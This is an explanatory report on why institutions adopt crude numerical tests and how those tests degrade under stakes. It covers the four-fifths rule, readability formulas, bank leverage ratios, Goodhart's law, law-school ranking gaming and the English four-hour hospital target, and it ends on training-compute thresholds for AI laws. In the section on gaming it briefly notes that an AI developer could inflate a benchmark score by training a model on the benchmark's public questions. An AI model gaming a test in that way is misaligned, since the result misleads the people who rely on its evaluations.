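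The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Some of those might be lawful, since employers have so much discretion. But if all 17 were real, the department had caught at most one in 17, a far lower sensitivity than any medical test described earlier.

### The dispute over the Guidelines in 2026

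While New York struggled to enforce its law, the federal government began dismantling the framework that the impact ratio came from. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional.

The opinion mainly argues that because almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, employers who fear liability will look at the racial results of their hiring and adjust them. Its leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself unlawful discrimination.

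The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It presumes that aptitude tests and school qualifications are related to the job, and it would require an employer to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists. Few employers would need a validation study. The opinion doesn't discuss the 80% cutoff, but the office denies that the exemption for tests without adverse impact solves the problem, because an employer must analyse its results by group to learn whether it qualifies.

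Supporters of the existing approach think it protects qualified people from irrelevant barriers. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends it in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the law's basic question, whether a screening device measures what the job requires, applies to software as well as to written exams. Automated tools can reject qualified applicants for reasons that nobody, not even the employer, can adequately explain, and she considers civil rights law one of the few ways to hold anyone accountable.

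The two sides also interpret the legal history differently. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court said that an employer's good intentions do not excuse a test that shuts people out and is unrelated to the job, and in 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that *Griggs* involved a company with a serious risk of deliberate discrimination, and that recent Supreme Court decisions call for reading the case more narrowly. Its opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts, which have not yet settled the constitutional question.

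The disagreement is partly about how employers respond to a low ratio. They can replace an irrelevant test with a better one, as supporters of the law want, or change whom they hire to improve the figures, as the Justice Department fears. Either response could raise the ratio from 0.7 to 0.85, so an investigator can't tell from the ratio which one the employer chose.

Two agencies have acted on the opinion. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the change took effect on 31 July and has limited practical effect on private employers. Federal agencies must still use selection procedures that are professionally developed and related to the job.

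The EEOC plans to go further and rescind its own version of the Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes two actions. One would withdraw the interpretive part, which includes the four-fifths rule, through a final rule projected for November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The other would end the related record-keeping requirements and must first go through public comment. By late October the commission had sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It appears not to have issued a final rule by early December.

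Title VII would remain in force after rescission, so private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims. Employers would still have to justify a test that disproportionately excludes a group, but would no longer have official instructions for doing so. National Law Review advises employers to keep their validation records because courts may continue to apply the same principles.

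The EEOC plans to withdraw the text that explains when not to trust the impact ratio. Employers in New York City would still have to publish the ratio, because the city defines it in its own rules, and the fairness toolkits would still calculate it.

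## Why do institutions choose a crude test, and what do they gain?

Insurance regulators, film funders, health services and civil rights agencies could all have let a qualified person judge each case instead of using a crude numerical test. But the test is cheaper, it protects the people who apply it, and in some settings it predicts better than the expert or elaborate model it replaces.

### Protection from suspicion

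The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numerical rules when outsiders distrust them. An official who rejects an application can answer a charge of bias more easily by pointing to a published cutoff than by defending their own judgement. In one of Porter's main examples, the US Army Corps of Engineers developed formal cost–benefit analysis while railways, power companies and rival agencies were attacking its projects. Experts whom the public already trusts need such rules less and tend to resist them.

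In 1970 the psychologist Robyn Dawes suggested that a University of Oregon committee share out fellowship cuts using a points system based on each department's merit and need. He was told "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system. The system had not become more accurate, but according to Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the committee had realised that cuts based on intuition were politically and ethically impossible.

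The readability laws fit Porter's account well. Expert judges disagree about which texts are clear, so an insurer could dispute a commissioner's opinion of its wording but not a syllable count. The depression questionnaires used by British family doctors also fit it. The health service, not the doctors, wanted the scores. The doctors belong to a trusted profession, and they apparently continued to rely on their own judgement while filling in the questionnaires. The sociologist Lamont (2012) links the spread of such performance measures to new public management, a style of government that uses targets and benchmarks to make public services more effective.

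The four-fifths rule fits this explanation less well. California's officials couldn't carry out a significance test, and the federal agencies had too many employers to investigate, so they would have needed a quick rule even if everyone had trusted them. The Swedish cinemas barely fit, because nobody had asked them to justify their programmes and the A rating brought them accusations of censorship. The Swedish Film Institute did have to account for public money, and it too relied on a number. It kept the Bechdel test out of its funding decisions but counted directors.

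### One scale for unlike things

In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, Espeland and Stevens (1998) define commensuration as comparing different things by a common metric, and analyse it as a form of power. Reading Ease puts car and life insurance policies on one scale, and the impact ratio does the same for written exams and interviews, so whoever chooses the scale also decides which differences to ignore.

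A common scale can settle an argument that expertise alone can't. In 1974 Denver's police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Dawes describes how the researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policy-makers what a bullet should achieve, then had ballistics experts rate the available bullets for stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policy-makers couldn't agree on how much each rating should count, so the researchers weighted all three equally. The winning bullet had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to injure people, and all parties accepted it. Most of the progress came from agreeing what to measure, because the ratings left only eight serious candidates. For each of the other bullets, there was an alternative at least as good on both stopping power and safety.

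Espeland and Stevens also discuss the stakes of calling something incommensurable, as the Swedish critics in effect did when they objected to scoring films. The case against a shared scale is weaker for insurance policies, which at least have a common purpose. But even an accepted scale can be less uniform than it looks. In the British payment scheme, for example, the two main questionnaires classified different numbers of patients as moderately to severely depressed.

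### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule settles what the law requires before anyone acts, such as a Reading Ease score of at least 40. A standard leaves an official or a court to settle it afterwards, as Minnesota's phrase about a policy "understandable to a person of average intelligence" would do without a score beside it. (In this legal sense, an institutional standard such as a minimum score is a rule.)

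*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. A rule is usually more expensive to create because somebody has to work out the answer in advance. A standard is more expensive to use because people have to predict what an official will decide, and the official has to examine each case. Suppose a careful rule costs 500,000 to write and 10 per case to apply, while a standard costs 5,000 to write and 1,000 per case. The rule becomes cheaper after 500 cases, so it suits questions that come up often.

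Borrowing an existing test changes this calculation, because the institution gets a rule without paying to develop one. If borrowing costs 5,000, the same as writing a standard, the rule is cheaper than the standard from the first case. This helps explain why state legislatures used a 1948 formula instead of commissioning one for insurance. But they also went without the research, such as testing contracts on adult policyholders, that might have made a purpose-built rule worth its price.

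Kaplow treats the choice between rules and standards as separate from the choice between simple and complex law. A rule can be very detailed, so a good reason to set the criteria in advance is not necessarily a reason to base them on sentence length and syllables. A simple rule will also cover some conduct it shouldn't and miss some it should.

*Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, a later paper, points out that waiting also has an advantage, because a regulator who first sees how firms act can learn what compliance costs them and set a more suitable requirement. But firms that guessed wrong then have to pay to adjust, so standards are more attractive when adjusting is cheap. An insurer can reword a policy fairly cheaply before selling it, so on this argument insurance law may need a fixed score less than its history suggests.

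Kaplow's comparison also fits the British payments to doctors. Checking that a practice has recorded a score takes seconds, but checking that its doctors have assessed severity properly would require someone to read the patients' notes. The comparison explains little about the Swedish rating, because that rating didn't require anybody to do anything.

### Can adding up a few numbers beat an expert?

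Dawes compared several ways of predicting how faculty would rate 111 students whom Oregon's psychology department had admitted to graduate school. The simplest method put each student's entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity on a common scale and added them up. The totals had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty ratings. Predictions from regression, which finds the weights that best fit past cases, correlated at 0.38 for students it had not been fitted to. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19.

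The committee's figure is weak evidence by itself. It covers only 23 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale over the years, and with a sample that small the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.56. The committee had also admitted all of these students, so the comparison leaves out any weak applicants it correctly rejected. But Dawes reports similar results elsewhere, and the table shows two of them alongside the Oregon study.

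| What people tried to predict | Cases | Predictors | Average judge | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades at Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study by Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated overall severity. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the recorded features did.

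A simple formula still needs an expert to choose its variables. The PHQ-9, for example, gives equal weight to nine symptoms that clinicians consider relevant. The Bechdel test doesn't fit this pattern, because nobody chose its three conditions to predict an outcome. Dawes's comparisons also gave the judges and the formulas the same information, in a form that could be coded as numbers, whereas a doctor who sees a patient in person may notice something that isn't on the form.

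The crudest formula in Dawes's article subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they have sex. It correctly classified 40 of 42 couples as happy or unhappy. Harford (2026) retells the story in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, with a warning to ask couples about their happiness before they start counting. One woman in a later study decided to divorce after seeing her totals.

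### The leverage ratio and bank failures

Dawes also describes a study in which 43 loan officers tried to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average they classified 74% of the firms correctly, while the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly. Bank regulators later debated a similar question about banks.

A bank's capital is, roughly, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio counts safer assets at less than their full value. Suppose a bank has capital of 4 and assets of 100, of which 50 are government bonds with a weight of zero and 50 are mortgages with a weight of 50%:

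- Leverage ratio: 4 ÷ 100 = 4%
- Risk-weighted ratio: 4 ÷ (50 × 0.5) = 16%

If the mortgages are much riskier than their weight implies, the second figure is misleadingly comfortable.

The first international agreement on bank capital, the Basel Accord of 1988, had only five risk weights. According to a 2013 speech published by BIS, an international bank for central banks, using the same weights everywhere was a defence against countries competing to have the weakest requirements. Later versions of the agreement let banks calculate weights with their own models. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) points out that the agreement grew from 30 pages to 616, and that a large bank might need several million calculations to apply it.

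Haldane and Madouros, who worked at the Bank of England, then checked how well the two ratios had predicted failures in the financial crisis. They looked at about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006, 37 of which later failed or needed government intervention. Those 37 banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the others', a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Their risk-weighted ratios had not been significantly different.

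Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021) followed this up in *Taking uncertainty seriously* with data on 116 banks, 42 of which failed. A leverage cutoff of 4.15% flagged 74% of the failures and 35% of the survivors, or roughly 31 banks that failed and 26 that didn't. That is reasonable for choosing which banks to examine but would be terrible for deciding which to close. The gap between the share of failures flagged and the share of survivors flagged was 39 points for leverage, but only about 22 for the risk-weighted ratio. Both cutoffs were the ones that worked best for these banks, so they would probably do worse in another crisis.

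The result does not hold for every kind of bank. Among 8,500 mostly small American banks, Haldane and Madouros found that the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. Aikman and colleagues found that the leverage ratio was a weaker guide for large American banks too. One possible reason is that American banks already had to meet a leverage limit, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets. Yang (2016), in *Predicting bank failures*, studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and also found that the ratios' predictive power varied across banks.

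These results are also hard to present as evidence that simple methods beat complex ones. Aikman and colleagues point out that the 2006 figures still used the simple weights of 1988, so neither study tested the banks' elaborate models. Aikman and colleagues' evidence about those models comes from simulations, in which simpler weights usually did better but the models did better on the riskiest loans.

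Regulators kept both ratios. The third Basel agreement added a minimum leverage ratio of 3%, although Haldane and Madouros calculated that about 4% would have struck the best balance between missed failures and false alarms. In *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty and systemic risk*, Trapanese considers the final version of the agreement a step back towards simplicity. The BSA, the trade body for building societies, responded to a British review with *Leverage Ratio Review Interim Report*, in which it wanted the leverage ratio to be only a cross-check, supplemented by judgement. That would make the ratio a screening test in the original sense, but building societies have an interest in this because they mainly hold mortgages, which usually get low risk weights.

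More recent work supports using ordinary accounting figures, though not a single cutoff. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports on a study of more than 5,000 American bank failures over 150 years. Banks typically had falling income and capital, rising losses and a growing dependence on expensive funding in the years before they failed.

### Why a simple rule can win when data are few

Aikman and colleagues explain the advantage of simple rules with a standard result from statistics:

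prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method is off on average, and variance is how much its predictions change from one sample of past cases to another. Noise is the error that no method can remove. A simple rule ignores relevant information, so it tends to have more bias. A complex model has many weights to estimate, and in a small sample those weights partly reflect chance.

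Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 3 and no parameters to estimate, so its mean squared error, leaving out noise, is always 9. A complex model has no bias, but its variance is 180 divided by the number of past cases. With 10 cases, the complex model's error is 18, twice that of the simple rule. With 20 cases the two errors are equal, and with 100 cases the complex model's error is 1.8.

Haldane and Madouros saw this happen with the small American banks. They fitted a model with five indicators of a bank's health to random samples and used it to predict failures among other banks. With samples of 100 banks, the model did worse than any of its indicators alone, and even worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. About 5% of the banks in the full data failed, so a typical sample contained only five failures for estimating five weights. With samples of 1,000 banks, the model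 did better than the assumption of equal risk but still worse than a single measure of liquidity.

Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs at least 15 to 20 cases per predictor before its weights do better than equal ones. His results are consistent with this. Regression did clearly better than equal weights for the psychiatric patients, with 78 cases per predictor, and slightly worse for the Illinois students, with nine. The Navy's readability formula also had nine, because the researchers fitted weights for two predictors to 18 passages. Its weights, 0.39 and 11.8, look precise but may therefore be no better than rounder ones.

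Institutions sometimes use a crude test even when there is enough data to build a more refined one. Researchers have PHQ-9 results and diagnostic interviews for more than 44,000 people, which is plenty for estimating a separate weight for each of the nine questions. Clinics give every question equal weight because adding up the points is easy.

### What a quick check saves

In the invented population of 1,000 cases, 100 are bad. The quick test costs 10 per case and flags 80 of the bad cases and 90 sound ones. A deep check costs 1,000 per case and catches 95% of bad cases.

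Giving everyone the deep check costs 1,000,000 and misses 5 bad cases. Giving everyone the quick test and then deep-checking only the 170 flagged cases costs (1,000 × 10) + (170 × 1,000) = 180,000. The quick test misses 20 bad cases, and the deep check misses 4 of the other 80 if the two tests err independently, for a total of 24. The table adds three other ways to spend the money.

| Approach | Cost | Bad cases missed |
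|---|---|---|
| Deep check for all 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 5 |
| Strict quick test, then 365 deep checks | 375,000 | about 10 |
| Middle quick test, then 170 deep checks | 180,000 | 24 |
| Deep check for 180 cases chosen at random | 180,000 | about 83 |
| Middle quick test only | 10,000 | 20, and 90 sound cases rejected |

Checking only the flagged cases saves 820,000 but misses 19 more bad cases. This is worthwhile if missing a bad case costs less than about 43,000, but not if a bad case could cause a disaster. The assumption that the two tests' errors are independent matters little here, because the total missed would be between 20 and 25 however the errors overlapped.

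An agency with a fixed budget gains even more. For 180,000, it can find 76 bad cases using the quick test, or about 17 by choosing cases at random. The civil rights agencies were in roughly this position when they adopted the four-fifths rule.

The option in the last row appeals to the institution because it saves the 170,000 that the deep checks would have cost and misses fewer bad cases than the two-stage approach. The people behind the 90 sound cases it rejects bear the loss.

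### How a crude test spreads

The four histories share several steps. Somebody has a need, and an available number seems to meet it. A law, contract or administrative procedure then gives the number a role, and forms or software make it easy to calculate. Over time, people tend to forget the makers' caveats.

| | Need | Number | Legal or administrative role | Tools | Caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
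| Readability | Clear policies without testing each on readers | Flesch's 1948 score | State insurance laws | Counting rules, then software | Mostly lost, though many regulators can accept a lower score |
| Bechdel test | Evidence about women on screen | A rule from a comic strip | Cinema seal, script reports | Fans' database | Repeated often |
| PHQ-9 | A quick measure of depression | A cutoff of 10 | Payments, recovery targets | A short form | The "gray zone" is missing from the recovery measure |
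| Four-fifths rule | Too many employers to investigate | 80% | Federal guidelines | Fairness toolkits | Kept in the guidelines, lost in software |

The Bechdel test fits this pattern least, because it never gained a role in law and the institutions that adopted it stayed open about its limits. The four-fifths rule differs at the second step, because California's panel had no existing number to use and had to agree on one. Institutions can also abandon a test after adopting it, as happened with the British payments for depression scores.

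These tests all spread, so they can't show how often a test fails to spread despite a real need for it and a convenient number. Film fans proposed many rivals to the Bechdel test, but institutions adopted only a few. Dawes describes a formula for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis that did better than any clinician known to have attempted the task. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried it but dropped it because it made obvious errors.

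Visible errors may help stop a test from spreading. Hospital staff can see when a formula has misjudged a patient they know, but an insurance commissioner seldom hears from a policyholder who misread a clause. Checking this would require a collection of abandoned tests, which are much harder to trace than the ones that became law.

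## What is lost once a crude test carries consequences?

Researchers usually measure a test's errors on subjects with little to gain by passing. Once money, permission or reputation depends on the result, those errors can become more common even if nobody changes the questions or the cutoff. The harm varies a lot. American law schools shifted money and effort towards whatever their rankings counted, while a waiting-time target in English hospitals distorted doctors' decisions but still appears to have saved lives.

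### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In 1970 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, helped show that the amount of money people held had a stable relationship with national income and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending in 1971, since a stable relationship would let it control the money supply through interest rates alone. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relationship broke down within a couple of years, largely because banks began to compete for deposits with much better interest rates.

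Similar equations failed in most developed countries around that time. Goodhart noticed that the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure of money the central bank had chosen as its guide. In 1975 he generalized this in what he calls "a jocular footnote", writing that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once a government relies on it to control something. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and covers far more than monetary policy.

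Goodhart's original law can hold even when nobody cheats. The British banks were pursuing profits under new rules, and nobody was judging them by the money supply.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell noticed the problem independently of Goodhart and, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), before him. Campbell argued that the more an indicator counts in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. An institution can therefore end up with worse schools or policing as well as a less accurate measure of them. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one of his cases, schools in Texarkana paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions from the final test.

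### Failures that need no strategic actor

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can stop tracking a goal. Only one of them requires a second party with its own aims.

| Type | What goes wrong | Second party needed? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scorers also selects for whatever else raised their scores | No | A basketball team picks players by height alone |
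| Extremal | The relationship changes at unusual values | No | A gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
| Causal | The tester's own action breaks the link | No | Windmills slow the wind that their builders had measured |
| Adversarial | Somebody else acts on the score for their own ends | Yes | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The cobra story, set in colonial India, may be a legend. The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), which treats regressional failure as the easiest kind to handle because a tester can correct for it. Suppose that every score is the sum of true quality and random error, and that both have an average of zero and follow a normal distribution. Then

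expected quality = score × (variance of quality) ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

If true quality and measurement error have equal variance, a case that scores 20 points above normal is on average only 10 points better than normal. A tester who knows the size of the error can discount the score, but can't remove the error without a better measure. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as more worrying because it can come with little warning.

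Navy researchers saw causal failure when they shortened sentences for recruits. Their changes improved the readability score far more than they improved comprehension, even though nobody in the experiment was trying to beat the formula.

Pushing a score upwards can be useless or even harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and prove that which one occurs depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. If very large gaps are fairly common, the highest scorers may owe their position mostly to error, and selecting them can do harm. Unlike a ranking, a cutoff puts some limit on this pressure, because a case gains nothing by scoring far above it.

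### Choosing cases that happen to pass

An institution can raise its pass rate by selecting cases that already pass, without improving any of them. The Swedish channel Viasat Film had a 100% pass rate on the Bechdel test one Sunday because it scheduled only films that already satisfied the test.

Selection does more damage when a service is supposed to help everyone. Campbell described an employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

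Repeated testing selects for luck. In the invented population of 1,000 cases, the test flags 80 of the 100 bad cases and 90 of the 900 sound ones. Suppose everyone it flags may take a fresh version, and that the errors of the two versions are independent:

- Of the 80 bad cases, 20% pass the second time, which adds 16 false passes to the original 20.
- Of the 90 sound cases, 90% pass the second time, which leaves only 9 false alarms.

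Allowing a second attempt raises the share of bad cases among those that pass from 2.4% to 3.9% (36 of 927). It may still be worth allowing, since it passes 81 sound cases that failed the first time, but the error rates the test's makers measured no longer apply.

### Gaming

Gaming a test means changing the score without changing what the score is meant to indicate. The Texarkana contractors did this when they taught students the answers, and an AI developer could do it by training a model on the questions in a public benchmark.

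Suppose half of the 80 flagged bad cases start to pass the test without improving. The table compares this outcome with one in which the same 40 cases pass because they have become sound.

| | Before | 40 bad cases game the test | 40 bad cases improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that pass | 830 | 870 | 870 |
| Published pass rate | 83% | 87% | 87% |
| Bad cases in the population | 100 | 100 | 60 |
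| False passes | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Bad share among passes | 2.4% | 6.9% | 2.3% |

The pass rate rises by the same amount either way, so an institution that publishes only this figure can report progress regardless. Outsiders can't tell which has happened without examining some of the cases that passed.

Gaming also makes the inspector's work look more efficient. Under the two-stage approach, before any gaming, the inspector gives 170 flagged cases a deep check, at a total cost of 180,000, and misses 24 bad cases. After the gaming, only 130 cases are flagged, so the total cost falls to 140,000, but the inspector misses 62 bad cases.

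### Law schools under the rankings

*Engines of Anxiety* (2016), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, examines how rankings by the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* changed American law schools. It draws on observation and more than 200 interviews with deans, other administrators and students. The ranking covers every accredited school and combines several proxies into one score. For much of the period they studied, surveys of a school's reputation counted for 40% of that score, and its students' median result on the LSAT, the standard admission test, counted for 12.5%.

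Some schools gamed their median score by putting applicants with lower scores in part-time programmes, which *U.S. News* did not count until 2009, or by accepting them as second-year transfers, whose scores were not counted. Schools could also count a graduate working in a beauty salon as employed. *U.S. News* and the American Bar Association later tightened the rules on reporting jobs, but Sauder doubted that this would solve the problem, calling it "a continual game" in an interview that GSRA (2016) reposted.

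Schools could also improve their rank by reporting higher spending. In 2005 the *New York Times* reported that the University of Illinois had counted its students' access to two legal databases as $8.78 million of spending, more than 80 times what it paid.

Espeland and Sauder also found that schools moved money and staff time away from people and activities the ranking ignored. They shifted scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high scores. They spent money on brochures for the academics and lawyers who filled in the reputation surveys. Careers staff spent time tracking down graduates to record their jobs, time they could have used to advise students who were still looking. This differs from gaming, because a school that uses scholarships to raise its median score really does have students with higher scores.

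Even honest effort could achieve little overall, because if every school spends money to raise its median by two points, none of them moves up relative to the others on that measure.

The interviews are good evidence that schools gamed the figures, since administrators had no obvious reason to invent embarrassing stories about their own profession. They are weaker evidence of how much the ranking changed what schools did. Espeland and Sauder had no comparison group of unranked American law schools, and other pressures, such as rising tuition fees, affected the same decisions. They also had no independent measure of whether the schools produced worse lawyers. Research on English hospitals has a more useful outcome measure, because official records show which patients died.

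### Crowding before the four-hour limit

Crowding occurs when an unusual number of cases fall just on the passing side of a cutoff. From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the requirement to 95% in 2010. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results, and in 2011–12 a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine equivalent to about $300 for every late patient, compared with the average payment of $140 it received for treating one.

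*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) examined 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. It found a very large spike in departures just before the four-hour mark. Data from a major American hospital showed no such spike.

The target's effect on patients was harder to measure, because every hospital was subject to the target and nobody had systematic records of waits from before it. The researchers assumed that it affected only patients who stayed between three hours and six hours forty minutes. They fitted a smooth curve to the waits outside that window and used the curve to estimate what waits inside the window would have been without the target. Then they made similar estimates for treatment and deaths, allowing for patients who left within four hours only because of the target.

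| Outcome | Estimated effect of the target |
|---|---|
| Time in the department, all patients in the window | 21 minutes shorter (8%) |
| Time in the department, patients moved to before four hours | 59 minutes shorter |
| Tests in the department | Up by 0.1 per patient (4.6%) |
| Admissions to a ward | Up by 4.6 percentage points (12%) |
| Procedures and length of stay on the ward | No significant change |
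| Treatment costs over 30 days | Up by about 5% |
| Deaths within 30 days | Down by 0.4 percentage points (14%) |
| Deaths within a year | Down by 3% |

Many of the extra admissions look like gaming. The additional patients received no significant extra care on the wards, and Gruber and colleagues conclude that they were largely admitted to meet the time limit. Yet deaths within a month fell by about one for every 250 patients affected.

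This result depends on the assumption that the patients whom doctors hurried through were similar to those who stayed longer than four hours. Gruber and colleagues tested it by comparing patient characteristics that the target could not have changed. The two groups matched on age and on the share who arrived by ambulance. Hurried patients were slightly more likely to be women and had a somewhat worse medical history. Neither difference had much effect on the estimates, and the worse medical history would tend to make the target look less beneficial than it was. Hospitals could also have recorded false times, but an analysis of the final digits of recorded waits suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of them.

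Shorter waits are a more likely reason for the fall in deaths than extra admissions. Across 36 groups of diagnoses, the most serious conditions had the largest cuts in waiting and the largest falls in deaths, but no larger increase in admissions. In their VoxEU summary, the researchers say this comparison is not causal, but think it strongly favours waiting time as the explanation. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports that another study, of more than 5 million English patients, found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours.

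If the benefit lasted only one year, the target cost about $43,000 for each year of life saved, slightly more than British authorities normally considered worth paying.

Some patients may have been worse off under the four-hour target. Gruber and colleagues found that when many people in a department were close to four hours, new arrivals who were likely to stay three or four hours waited longer, but they found no such effect on patients with shorter expected stays. Christopher Hood and Gwyn Bevan, who studied health targets in the early 2000s, also reported that some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours. Gruber and colleagues' records would not show this harm because they start when a patient enters the department.

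The four-hour target counts a five-hour wait and a twelve-hour wait as the same failure. Once a patient has waited more than four hours, staff can improve the hospital's figures only by attending to someone else. The fines and the deadline therefore gave staff no reason to hurry for the patients who had waited longest, though professional duty still did.

The estimates compare hospitals under the target with the same hospitals, staff and computer systems without a deadline, so they don't measure everything that changed after 2004. They also describe 2011–13, when hospitals were close to meeting the target. A deadline that most departments can't meet might have quite different effects.

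### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when an institution keeps a test because other things have come to depend on it, even after the reasons for choosing it have weakened. The Independent (2019) reported that a review in March 2019 recommended replacing the four-hour target, which English hospitals had not met since 2015. According to The Conversation, critics pointed out that no evidence supported four hours in particular as the right limit. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine nevertheless wanted to keep the target alongside any new standards.

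The college had a reasonable case, given the evidence about deaths. Replacing the target would also have interrupted years of records for one of the few measures that, according to Nuffield Trust, allow comparisons between all four countries of the UK. The health service eventually kept the four-hour limit and set easier interim goals, such as meeting it for 76% of patients by March 2024.

A replacement might not have been much better. One proposal was to use the average wait, which the King's Fund illustrated with four imaginary departments. All four averaged 173 minutes, but each was dysfunctional in a different way.

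Law schools have even less power to drop their test, because an outside magazine runs it. In November 2022 Yale and Harvard announced that their law schools would stop giving data to *U.S. News*, and dozens of others followed. The magazine changed its formula to rely more on public data and kept ranking them. Yale shared first place in the next edition. A school that refuses to take part is still affected by its rank as long as applicants and employers read the ranking.

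### When a crude test degrades least

A test keeps more of its sensitivity if faking a pass is expensive. Suppose the cost of faking is spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 across the 80 flagged bad cases. If a pass is worth 500, 40 of them will fake it, as in the example above. If it is worth only 100, 8 will, and the test's sensitivity falls from 80% to 72%. If it is worth 1,000, all of them will, and the test catches nobody. Questions that work well when the result is used for advice can therefore fail completely when a licence depends on it.

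The effect of higher stakes also depends on how hard it is to improve. An insurer can raise a policy's readability score by replacing commas with semicolons, which takes much less work than making the policy clear. When real improvement takes less work than faking it, higher stakes can lead people to do what the institution wanted.

A test also degrades less if what it measures is part of the goal. A patient with a serious illness benefits from seeing a doctor sooner, whatever the hospital's motive for hurrying. This may be why the four-hour target did some good despite the placeholder admissions. The median LSAT score is further from a law school's goal, because the school can raise it by recruiting different students without improving its teaching.

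People can't easily game a test if they don't know what it measures or when it will take place. The US tax authority uses a secret formula to score returns and help decide which ones to audit, so taxpayers can't easily work out which figures to adjust to stay below the cutoff. Early checks on waits in English emergency departments were more predictable, and according to Bevan and Hood, some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring.

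A test can reasonably be kept secret if it only selects cases for a closer look. Secrecy is much harder to justify when failing has legal consequences, because an insurer, for example, can't write a policy to meet a standard that the regulator won't disclose. People who take a secret test repeatedly may also work out from their own results what helps them pass.

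## How well does training compute work as a legal threshold for AI models?

Some AI laws use training compute as a scope trigger, meaning their duties apply only to models whose training took more than a set number of calculations. This threshold identifies the most expensive models fairly well. It identifies dangerous models less reliably, and it has been getting worse at this because developers now get more ability out of each calculation than they did when legislators chose the figures.

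### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. A language model learns by predicting tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, explain the usual estimate. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more:

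training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Doubling the tokens raises the total to 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold.

The estimate works well for ordinary language models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 given by a much more detailed calculation.

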